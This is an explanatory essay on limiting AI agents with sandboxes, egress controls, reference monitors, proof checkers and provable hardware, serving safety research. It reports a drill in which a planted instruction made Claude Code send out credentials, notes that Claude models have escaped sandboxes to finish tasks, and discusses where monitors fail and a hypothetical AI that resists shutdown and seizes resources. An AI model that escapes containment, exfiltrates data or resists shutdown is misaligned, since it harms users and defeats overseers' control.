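# Constraining powerful AI systems with external scaffolding and trusted infrastructure

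## What does it mean to constrain an AI system from outside?

An external constraint on an AI system is a limit enforced by the software and hardware around the system, regardless of what the system has learned to value. Examples include an environment that cuts a program off from most files and networks, a checker that requires a proof before an action takes effect, and a chip that will not run unapproved work. The other broad approach is alignment, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) drew the same distinction earlier, using "containment" for measures that restrict what an AI can do to the rest of the world and "goal safety" for measures that give it safe goals. A developer can use both approaches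 at once. Unlike alignment, an external constraint depends on trusted infrastructure, meaning the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a safety claim to hold and that the AI must not be able to alter.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to fix a fault in a company's billing software. The assistant has to read files, run commands and fetch code libraries over the network. The programmer's passwords for the company's cloud account are on the same machine, and the connection that brings libraries in can also carry data out. The assistant doesn't need the passwords, but nothing about the task stops it from reading them and sending them to a stranger.

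This happened in a February 2026 drill at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by the company's engineers, describes how a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, with instructions that contained a harmful request of this kind. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 tries. The safeguards trained into the model relied on the assumption that whoever types an instruction wants its result, which was false here. The engineers add that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

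More training makes an assistant less likely to obey harmful instructions planted in the text it reads. On a benchmark of such attacks, Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's answers. Another response is to keep passwords out of the environment where the assistant works and block outgoing connections except to approved addresses. The assistant can still obey the harmful instruction, but it has no passwords to send. The engineers describe this as setting a boundary on what a model can reach, whereas training shapes what it tends to do.

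### Terms

The coding assistant is an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot in that it repeats a loop of planning, trying something and adapting its strategy to the outcome. The coding assistant goes through this loop when it runs a test, reads the error and edits the file again. A model that answers one question about the error does not, so it isn't an agent.

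A language model does none of this running and editing by itself. Ordinary software, called the *scaffold*, feeds it input, runs its tool calls and holds its permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in much the same way, for an agent's tools and the code that combines them with the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for assembling the agent before its first prompt, and calls the layer that then runs the tools and enforces safety rules the "harness". From here on, "scaffold" covers both.

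"Scaffolding" has another meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) proposes using limited, provably safe AI systems to build stronger successors. The name refers to the wooden form that supported an ancient stone arch during construction and was removed once the arch could stand. Omohundro's scaffold is temporary support for building something else, whereas the scaffold around a coding agent stays in place for as long as the agent runs.

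A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts the files, processes and network connections a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent change files in the current project folder and connect only to approved servers. The network limit is an *egress control*, a rule enforced outside the program about where it may send data. *Beyond permission prompts* argues that both limits are necessary, because without the network limit an agent could send out any sensitive file it can read, and without the file limit it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

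The *trusted computing base* is the set of all components that must work correctly for a security property to hold, and it tends to be larger than one would guess. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs each of a coding agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system, works out what the command did, and makes the changes permanent only if a policy permits them. Its trusted computing base includes the core of the operating system (the kernel), the layer that traces a program's calls to the kernel, the software that maintains the disposable copy, the network proxy, the code that interprets the traces, and the proof checker, compiler and runtime of the language in which the policy is written.

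A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. One of Tether's rules permits the upload of a file only if its contents are labeled "public". Sistla and colleagues illustrate this rule with a status report, which the agent may upload, and a confidential inventory, which it may read but not upload. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, the label moves with the contents, and the upload command that worked before now fails. A monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its specification, a limit that *Agenra* (2026) acknowledges for a similar checker.

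*Formal verification* is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets a stated specification. Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, so a policy's author can prove, for example, that the policy never permits network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The proof applies only to the system as modelled. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes formal verification as seeking certainty about a technical claim subject to certain assumptions. For Tether, the main assumption is that it has interpreted the agent's commands correctly. If its tracing misses an effect, data can still leave even though the proof is valid.

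*Attestation* is a signed report from a computer's hardware that identifies the software running on it. Before loading a valuable model onto a rented server, a company could require this report and withhold the model if the software were not the approved version. The report doesn't show whether the software is any good.

### The reference monitor

The United States Air Force faced a version of this problem half a century ago. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Guards and locked doors would not stop such a user, who would already have legitimate access and could run his own programs. An AI agent on a company's machine is in much the same position.

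The answer that Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out for the Air Force was the *reference monitor*. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson required three things of any working version:

1. It must always be invoked. If some programs can act without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the monitor.
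2. It must be tamper-proof, since a checker that its subjects can alter protects nothing.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works in all cases.

The size requirement matters because only a complete analysis could support the claim that there is no way around the monitor, and complete analysis is feasible only for something small. Air Force practice at the time included "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems, but Anderson thought they provided little assurance. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but the system's security remains unknown after a failed attempt.

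Anderson then applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was off most of the time the operating system was working on the program's behalf, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor during that time, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. Testers had also broken into the system several times already, so it did not meet the requirement against tampering.

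Recent designs for agents draw on the same idea, and the same requirements reveal their weak points. *Kairos* (2026) addresses the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. It places its monitor where the agent's machine exchanges data with the outside, because a monitor placed where the scaffold dispatches tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. *Agenra* states that its users must protect the monitor and its path to the tools from modification. Tether does less well on size because, although its policy checker may be compact, its trusted computing base includes the host operating system's whole kernel. A general-purpose kernel such as Linux is far larger than the system that Anderson judged too big to analyse completely. Sistla and colleagues fairly describe trusting the kernel as standard in sandboxing research, but this practice falls short of Anderson's 1972 standard.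 Later sections assess each proposal against his three requirements.

### What the limit has to withstand

How strong a limit must be depends on what the AI might do. There are three threat models. In the first, the AI makes a mistake, such as misreading a folder name and deleting the wrong files. In the second, an attacker's text steers the AI, as when an agent follows instructions in a web page or document it reads. In the third, the AI works against its limits. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes nearly the same three threats, which it calls misjudgment, manipulation and active attack.

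An AI can work against its limits without being malicious. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox in order to finish a task. It also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The motive makes little difference to the designer of the limits, who now has to deal with a system that searches for gaps rather than one that finds them only by accident.

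A limit that is sufficient against error can therefore fail completely against opposition. Suppose the scaffold refuses to upload the confidential inventory and recognises it by its file name. The rule works well against an agent that attaches the wrong file by accident. But it depends on file names matching their contents, and an agent working against the rule controls both. The rule then fails even though its code runs as intended. This is partly why Tether attaches its labels to contents. Anderson found the same pattern across the commercial computers of 1972, whose designers had assumed a benign environment and whose controls existed "to contain accidents or errors".

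An AI steered by an attacker's text falls somewhere in between. The model itself is not trying to get past its limits, but the attacker is, and can use the model's skill to do so. Sistla and colleagues therefore treat the model as entirely untrusted. They assume that an adversary knows the full policy and can make the model issue any command. But they exclude kernel flaws and sandbox escapes, which a very capable opponent would look for. An early paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), argued that containment needs several overlapping layers because a highly capable AI might discover flaws unknown to its keepers. With overlapping layers, a flaw in one component does not defeat the whole system.

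Wang and colleagues go much further and claim provable safety against an AI of infinite intelligence and maximal hostility. Their argument relies on cryptography, since no amount of intelligence helps an attacker guess a 256-bit key if the underlying mathematics holds and the key stays secret. But the claim assumes that the AI and the critical system it commands run on physically separate devices, that the AI attacks only through software and networks, and that humans can write safety rules that would suffice if fully enforced. The last assumption matters most, because a cryptographic signature can show that nobody has altered a rule but not that the rule was adequate.

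### The attraction and the price

External limits are useful because they can work regardless of the model's motives. Even if a developer cannot tell whether a model has picked up a bad goal, they can still establish that a password never entered the sandbox. Anthropic notes that such a password cannot leak from there, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an outside attacker.

A hard boundary also reduces how much people have to supervise. Claude Code originally required users to approve each risky step, and they approved roughly 93% of the requests, paying less attention as they received more of them. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

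*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a study of how a developer might argue that a system is safe to deploy, breaks the argument from isolation into two claims: the AI can influence the world only through a few intended channels, and it cannot achieve anything unacceptable through them. The paper rates the approach strong on practicality and on the maximum strength of the argument, but weak on scalability. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the low one is easy to believe. While the first claim concerns the infrastructure, the second concerns the AI and gets harder to defend with each more capable model, even if the sandbox doesn't change.

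The main drawback is that constraints make the assistant less useful. It downloads code libraries over the same connection that could leak passwords, so blocking that connection entirely leaves it unable to fix some faults. Anthropic describes a similar tradeoff in the temporary container where its chat product, claude.ai, runs code. The possible damage is minimal, but Claude can do very little there because it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files.

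Finer rules block less harmless work, but they still block some. On two benchmarks of coding work, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one and 5.0% on the other. Some of these wrong refusals happen because Tether cannot track each byte through an arbitrary program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as possibly containing data from the first. *Kairos* makes the more general point that a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions has incomplete information about where data came from and what the user intended, so it must err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

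The usefulness of broader access also creates steady pressure to loosen the limits. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have immediately refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine and had made the company's developers more productive.

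## Can limited, proven systems be used to build stronger ones safely?

Commercial pressure loosens an AI system's limits whether or not anyone has shown that the looser version is safe. Computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, which would loosen them deliberately, one stage at a time, with a proof at each stage. He thinks society needs computing infrastructure that can withstand harmful autonomous systems, but that designing it will probably take powerful autonomous systems, which could themselves cause harm. In his slides for a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), he wrote, "Conundrum: Need AIs to do this!" The strategy is meant to get around this problem.

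In the arch analogy behind the strategy's name, the wooden form stands for a series of provably safe AI systems. The early systems are tightly limited. They help people model human values and forms of government, and they construct safety proofs for more powerful, less limited successors.

The analogy reflects the dangers of the construction period, which exist even if the finished product would be safe. It fits less well in another respect, because each AI system in the series would design its own replacement, while a wooden form has no part in designing the arch.

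### Why the early systems need limits

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, argues that almost any goal, pursued rationally and without restraint, leads to harmful behaviour. His example is a robot whose designer gave it the single goal of winning as many chess games as possible against good players, and never mentioned survival or money. The robot would win no games if it were unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Money and computing power would improve its chess, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. It would also resist an owner who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

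The argument assumes a system that maximises expected utility, which means it scores each possible outcome for desirability, weights the scores by probability and picks the action with the best total. Omohundro expects designers to build such systems because they gain from doing so when the stakes are high. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, for example, uses two interceptors at $50,000 each to stop one incoming missile, which may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. Its control system has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of firing.

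No real system can do the full calculation. With S possible inputs, A possible actions and N moments of choice, it takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps, so ten inputs, ten actions and twenty moments of choice require about 2 × 10^41 steps. Omohundro claims that a sufficiently powerful approximation has the same drives, and that a weaker one has a reason to acquire the resources it lacks.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this line of argument intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. That seems right, because Omohundro stipulates that the chess robot cares only about chess, and how closely real AI systems resemble it is an empirical question. But limiting a system's resources is worthwhile even if the resemblance is loose, since the limit also contains a system that is merely careless.

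Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, lists the limits that an early system should provably obey:

- It runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
- It reliably shuts down under specified conditions.
- It improves itself only in ways that keep these limits in place.

The 2011 slides also apply these limits to any computation the program starts, so it cannot delegate the forbidden work. As a general fallback, the system shuts itself down if anything in its environment leaves a tightly specified range.

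These limits prevent the chess robot from running on a bank's computers, even though its goals may still give it a reason to. They are also comparatively easy to prove, because they concern the machine rather than the world. Engineers can write a formal model of a server and its programming environment and then prove that a program never leaves that server, but nobody has a comparable model for proving that a system harms no one.

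A proven limit applies whatever the system's goals are, but Omohundro advises against relying on proof alone. A proof is only as reliable as its model of the machine, and a system with a motive to break its limits would look for places where that model is wrong. He cites research in which a secret key leaked between two virtual machines that shared a host but were assumed to be separate. He therefore wants builders to choose goals that make the system "want" to obey, in addition to proving that it will. Such goals aren't enough on their own either, because the system may fail to find an action that complies, or may understand the constraint differently from the people who wrote it. So the strategy depends partly on the AI's own goals, although the proof is meant to catch failures of those goals.

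Omohundro (2008) had earlier doubted one of these limits, writing that trying to stop or limit self-improvement would probably not be viable in the end and that people should find a way to channel it. One can reconcile this with the later strategy, which restricts self-improvement only for a time and then channels it into designing successors. But if such limits cannot last, the builders must finish those successors before the limits fail.

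### One step of the sequence

Omohundro outlines the sequence without giving a detailed protocol for any single step, but the components he describes are enough to reconstruct one. Suppose system A designs software and runs on one server with no network connection. Its builders want a successor, B, that is allowed to use ten servers.

1. People prove that A stays within its limits, using a formal model of its server. They have to trust that the model matches the real machine.
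2. People write a specification for B: it uses these ten servers and no others, and it stops on command. A then produces a design for B and a proof that the design meets the specification. The builders have to trust A's limits to hold while it works, and they have to trust their own specification. They need not trust A's honesty or skill.
3. A checker goes through the proof, testing whether each small step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If any step fails, B never runs. The builders have to trust the checker, the rules of its logic and the computer it runs on.
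4. The builders shut A down, compile the design and start B on its ten servers. They have to trust that the running program is the one the proof describes, and that their model of the ten servers is accurate.

The scheme works only because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Checking is mechanical, even when the proof is about a complicated program and finding it might take abilities that no person has. Omohundro points out that proof checkers are short and easy to write, and that people can inspect them directly. Such a checker meets Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely, and it lets people rely on a proof that none of them could have found.

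A correct proof can turn out to be worthless at the switch from A to B. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his Turing Award speech how a corrupted compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) could plant a hidden entrance in Unix without leaving any trace in the source code. A proof about the source code would still be valid, but the assumption that the running program does what its source code specifies would be false. Omohundro concludes that builders need formal methods at every level of the system, with the human-checked proof checker at the bottom.

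B's safety does not depend on A's good intentions, since a sound checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. But every stage relies on the same trusted infrastructure, which consists of the checker, the compiler and the models of the hardware. Every later system inherits any mistake in that infrastructure, and adding more stages does not correct it.

Small, independent risks of failure also add up across stages. Omohundro accepts that constraints on a physical machine can only hold with some probability, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit of memory. If each of ten stages had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 9.6%. The usual remedy is redundancy. The Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation in two arithmetic units and compared the results.

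Omohundro wants the early systems to model human values, and those models would presumably inform the specifications for later systems. No proof checker can verify such a model, because a claim about what people value is not a theorem. If A gets the model wrong or slants it, B can come with a valid proof that it meets the wrong specification.

### Who verifies the first system?

No earlier AI can help to verify the first system in the series, so Omohundro proposes restricting it so heavily that people can manage the proof by themselves. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he counts more than a hundred formal-methods systems and notes that people have used them on hardware, cryptographic protocols, compilers and operating systems. Intel began to verify its hardware formally after a division error in its Pentium chip cost it $475 million. In 2013, Omohundro judged that existing hardware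 was probably reliable enough for systems that only compute and do not act on the physical world.

In the same 2015 post, Omohundro calls the world's technological infrastructure "woefully buggy, insecure, and sloppy". He wants to replace it with a verified stack running from the hardware up to the networks, and he expects intelligent systems to help a great deal once there is a "trust foundation" on which to use them safely. People would therefore have to build that foundation without the help that would make the rest of the work practical. Verified compilers and operating systems are good evidence that people can build the parts, but the proof about A also requires all the parts beneath A to fit together.

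The early limits apply to any program, so the first system, A, could be a model whose reasoning nobody understands, running inside an enclosure that people have verified. Proving safety gets harder with each successor, because each is supposed to be less limited. A proof about B's enclosure may be enough if B only computes, but if B negotiates contracts or runs a laboratory, the proof has to cover what B chooses to do.

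The strategy is weakest here. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, concluded that AI acting autonomously in arbitrary domains looks particularly difficult to verify. It drew on a 2010 report in which the United States Air Force said that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that only relatively low levels of autonomy could be certified because suitable verification methods were lacking.

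Omohundro acknowledges the problem. In 2013 he expected that defining safety constraints for uncontrolled settings would itself probably require intelligent systems. In 2015 he wrote that specifying safety was more challenging for systems that engage directly with the world, and that he would present approaches later. He returned to proof requirements in a 2023 paper with the physicist Max Tegmark. His plan is fairly concrete for the early stages, but for the later stages, where the benefits are largest, it relies on the earlier systems to work out how to proceed safely.

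Omohundro still insists on proof because he sees no other way to justify deployment. An AI that learned human morality through reinforcement learning (training by reward) might be safe, he says, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure enough of that. He reasons that a responsible builder needs a very convincing argument, and that a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. But a safety argument can't consist of proof alone. A proof establishes something about a model, and only observation and testing can support the claim that the model fits the world, as his own warning about theorems implies. Proof can reduce how much of the argument depends on such evidence.

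### Drexler's narrow specialists

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, addresses a harder case in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He assumes that AI systems can already build AI systems smarter than themselves, that nobody can read their contents, and that people will use them regardless. His main tool is to limit the knowledge available to a system, whereas Omohundro's approach limits what a system can use and do.

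The process begins with instructing a capable AI to rewrite an AI system so that it is as small as possible but can still learn. Size is measured by minimum description length (MDL). Facts about the world take up space and do not help a system pass tests of general learning ability, so the rewriting tends to discard them. Drexler's example is vocabulary. A system with no language data cannot guess whether its teachers will speak Chinese, English or Klingon. Detailed plans for acting in the world also depend on facts about the world, so the rewriting should discard them too.

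Developers then teach separate copies of this nearly empty learner, each from audited material on a single subject. They can shrink each specialist again to remove its ability to learn, or restart it from a saved state after every task so it accumulates nothing. Finally, they connect the specialists.

Drexler illustrates this with an engineering example in which a user wants a wing for a hypersonic aircraft. One component discusses the requirements with the user in words and sketches, and another converts them into a formal physical description. Design generators propose wings, evaluators score them using simulations, and a curator files the best in a catalogue. The components that deal with the user do none of the engineering, and those that design the wing receive a physics problem with no information about the user or the company. The system as a whole can be superhuman at designing wings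 even though no component has the knowledge to plan anything else.

Drexler's approach requires much less mathematics than Omohundro's sequence and can be used with systems that nobody understands, but it gives weaker assurance. Drexler says the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system with unconstrained abilities. He also says that the reasoning used to design a circuit is on a continuum with the reasoning used to plan a strategy. It can also be very hard to judge what a system might infer from the material it has.

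The plan also assumes that the AI doing the rewriting isn't already working against its developers. If they suspect it is, Drexler would have them go back to an earlier, harmless version and start again. In 2015 he could present the separation of learning from knowledge as normal research practice, but the language-model agents of 2026 get much of their ability from training on broad human text, which he wanted to ration.

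### Builders who ignore the plan

Neither proposal restrains a builder who doesn't follow it. Omohundro considers this a serious threat because he thinks harmful systems are easier to build than safe ones. Once the design of a powerful system is widely available, a simple change to its utility function could produce one that seizes resources or destroys other systems. Such a system would also have no safety limits and could use its resources more efficiently, so safe systems would need more resources to match it.

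The second half of his strategy is therefore infrastructure that detects dangerous systems and stops them. He compares these systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out early and extremely hard to contain later. It would be best to prevent a harmful system from being built, next best to catch it soon after deployment, and worst to fight it once it has gained significant resources. He does not know how large an advantage defenders would need in that last case, and he says people must find out.

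Early detection suggests pervasive surveillance, and Omohundro himself raises the conflict with freedom. He suggests that intelligent systems could look only for precisely specified kinds of dangerous behaviour while provably keeping everything else private. A monitor in a data centre might report that a program was copying itself to other machines without permission, and reveal nothing about any other program. That would be an improvement on a human inspector who sees everything. But the privacy guarantee depends on keeping the list of dangerous behaviours narrow, so someone has to write a short, precise list and resist adding to it, even though a shorter list misses more.

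How much monitoring is needed depends on who can build a dangerous system. Faggella (2015), in *Designing AI Infrastructures that Sustain the Human Race*, an article based on an interview with Omohundro, claims that inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons at known sites, but that writing an advanced AI takes only a PC and a basement. This is no longer true of the most capable systems. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, relays the view that frontier capabilities are now very expensive to match. High costs leave fewer builders to monitor, but they do not stop a finished system from spreading.

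A cautious builder who waits for a proof at every stage accepts a delay that rivals can skip. Omohundro described this kind of competitive pressure in 2013. He wrote that in high-frequency trading and missile defence, waiting for a human decision can mean losing, and that competition would drive an arms race towards autonomy. In the 2015 interview he advised developing the technology "very carefully and very slowly", but this works only if rivals slow down too.

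Wiblin says that by 2026 the leading companies were trying to get AI systems to design their successors as soon as possible. Bengio proposes a safer route, an AI built to model what is true rather than to pursue goals, but critics say it may arrive too late to matter. That objection applies at least as strongly to a sequence of systems that stops for a proof at every stage. Omohundro's best answer is the infrastructure for detection and enforcement, but Self-Aware Systems' *Minds Making Minds* (2011), another set of his slides, lists policing and other external forces as long-term measures, to come after provable constraints and well-chosen goals. A careful builder would need these protections as soon as a careless one had a comparable system.

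## How would a proof requirement stop an unsafe action?

In Omohundro's sequence, a checker examines one proof before each new system starts. A checker can also stand between a running AI and the equipment it controls, so that the equipment acts only when the AI supplies a valid proof that the action meets a specification.

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank. The level must stay at or below 90 litres, and at least 2 litres drain away at each step. The tank holds 84 litres, and the AI asks to let in 8. The level can then reach at most 84 + 8 − 2 = 90 litres, so the gate in front of the valve accepts the request. If the AI asks for 9 litres instead, the level could reach 91, so the gate rejects the request, regardless of the AI's reasons for making it.

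A gate this simple could do the sum itself. But if the AI proposes a thousand valve movements across a network of connected tanks, proving that the whole plan is safe may be too hard for any simple program. The AI then has to supply the proof, and the gate only has to check it.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols that starts from agreed axioms and proceeds by fixed rules. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, describe finding one as a search through candidate strings, whose number grows exponentially with their length. A two-symbol alphabet allows about a trillion strings of length 40, but splitting the problem into two, each with a 20-symbol proof, leaves only about two million to search. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect AI provers to improve a great deal by breaking problems into subgoals, as human mathematicians do.

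Checking whether a string is a valid proof takes a single mechanical pass, and the program that does it can be very short. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* cites another of 708 lines.

The gate, like the checker in Omohundro's sequence, doesn't rely on the AI's honesty or skill. If the axioms are consistent and the checker has no faults, no AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

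A proof requirement rules out only the outcomes that people thought to forbid, so an AI with bad goals can still choose the worst of the actions that pass. The AI controlling the tank, for example, could let in no water and leave a factory dry, because the specification only covers overfilling.

The scheme also fails if the AI can't find proofs, since the equipment then does nothing. Tegmark and Omohundro report rapid progress in finding proofs, with one AI system proving 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and another proving 82.6% in 2022. But those are mathematical theorems, and a safety proof usually concerns a program or a machine. In his later essay, Omohundro wrote that AI systems were not yet good enough at producing verified code to affect the software industry, though they were improving fast.

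### Proof-carrying code

People used this asymmetry on ordinary software long before anyone proposed it for advanced AI. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system's kernel to run untrusted code. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee called the program and its proof together *proof-carrying code*.

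The proof requirement was tested on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic to pass on. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. After that the filters ran with no safety checks, and they were faster than filters made safe in other ways. Finding a proof took more than a thousand times as long as checking it, even for these tiny programs. Lee (1996) gives about 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no help, and sometimes a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic.

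Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI systems to consist of such code. They divide the work into four tasks:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the system needs.
2. Write the specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Write the code.
4. Prove that the code meets the specification.

AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them notice what they had left out. People would also prevent the AI from controlling the checker.

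Under this proposal, Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look too messy to verify. They call this view controversial. Neural networks would still discover how to do a task, but someone would then have to turn that ability into ordinary code.

Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways of doing so. A language model could write the code directly, much as a physicist writes down the laws of motion after years of handling objects. But humans are the only species that does this well, so they worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence to do it, in which case the method would become available only after the systems it was meant to control. Alternatively, a second AI could inspect the first AI's trained network and extract the algorithm. This would automate *mechanistic interpretability*,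 the study of how networks compute their answers.

Tegmark and Omohundro predict that the translation will not reduce performance. They argue that neural networks succeed because they are easy to train, and that conventional code can run the finished algorithm just as efficiently. That may be true for a task with a compact algorithm, such as sorting a list. It is far less obvious for a language model's command of ordinary speech, because nobody knows whether a compact algorithm for that exists. If the code performed worse than the network, a developer would have a strong reason to keep using the network.

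### From code to machines

Proof-carrying code protects a computer only if the computer requires the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore extend the requirement to *provably compliant hardware*, devices that provably meet a formal specification. An example is a graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that will not run a program without a valid proof. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks a proof before allowing a physical action. The name comes from "smart contracts", blockchain programs that carry out a transaction when certain conditions hold.

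For example, a delivery drone operator's AI might plan a route and attach a proof that it avoids every no-fly zone on an official list. A provable contract in the flight controller checks the proof and starts the motors only if the proof is valid. It refuses a route through a no-fly zone, and it also refuses a harmless route if the AI failed to prove it harmless.

Anyone who could replace the checking program could get around the contract, so the controller's chip must be provably compliant hardware. The chip runs only programs that carry a proof that they meet its specification, so it refuses a replacement that would skip the route check. The list of zones also has to change from time to time, which creates another way around the contract. Tegmark and Omohundro block it with a *provable meta-contract*, which checks proposed changes to other contracts. The meta-contract might require a vote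 by the aviation authority and refuse a new list that lacked one.

The chip needs a proof about a program, which it checks once and can remember, whereas the flight controller needs a proof about one particular route, so it has to check a new one for every flight. Checking each route lets the contract work with a route planner that nobody understands, because the proof doesn't refer to how the planner works. Omohundro emphasises this use in *Regulating AGI*, where he describes a provable contract as a gatekeeper between an AI and whatever the AI acts on, executing an action if and only if its proof checks out.

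Of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, the design best meets the one for small size, though not quite as well as the figure of 300 lines suggests. Those lines run on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a chip, and an error in any of them could turn a refusal into an acceptance. Protection against tampering depends on secure chips and on sensors that detect interference, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

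The hardest requirement to meet is that the monitor always be invoked. A proof check on one drone doesn't stop another drone that lacks one. To stop a terrorist group that uses AI to make and spread a virus, Tegmark and Omohundro would put proof checks in the AI that designs molecules, the data centres, the chip factories, the DNA synthesis machines and the drones. If one check were missed, several others would remain. But this would need a worldwide standard for all powerful hardware. They compare such a standard to the approval of new drugs, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

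### The three parts of a guarantee

The tank's gate relied on two facts besides the arithmetic: the limit of 90 litres, and the claim that at least 2 litres drain at each step. In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined fifteen other researchers in a paper that gives each of these a separate place. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety built from three components:

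- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the tank, the new level is the old level plus the inflow minus the drainage, and the drainage is at least 2 litres.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The level must never exceed 90 litres.
- The *verifier* establishes that the AI, or its proposed output, satisfies the specification according to the world model.

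Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could confirm that the AI never asks for more than 8 litres at once, but not whether that limit prevents an overflow.

Dalrymple and colleagues also define guaranteed safety formally. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a range people have declared permissible. For the tank, ψ could be the probability that the level stays within its limit, with 1 as the only permissible value.

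The world model returns a *set* of distributions because there are two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes an engineer knows the odds, as with a part that fails once in ten thousand uses, and sometimes nobody knows more than the range of possibilities. The tank's model deals with the second kind. It allows any drainage from 2 litres upwards, so the proof has to hold for every amount in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. An accurate model of human behaviour would be close to a human-level AI itself, so they would list the things a person might do and require safety in every case, which means fewer actions will pass as the list grows.

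A guarantee can be a proof that failure is impossible, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate of that probability that is sure to approach the true value with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it succeeded. The table condenses their scales, whose numbers can't be compared across rows.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
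|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models formally verified against the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
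| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: tests, from ad hoc to partly randomised; 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: methods that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof that people can read |

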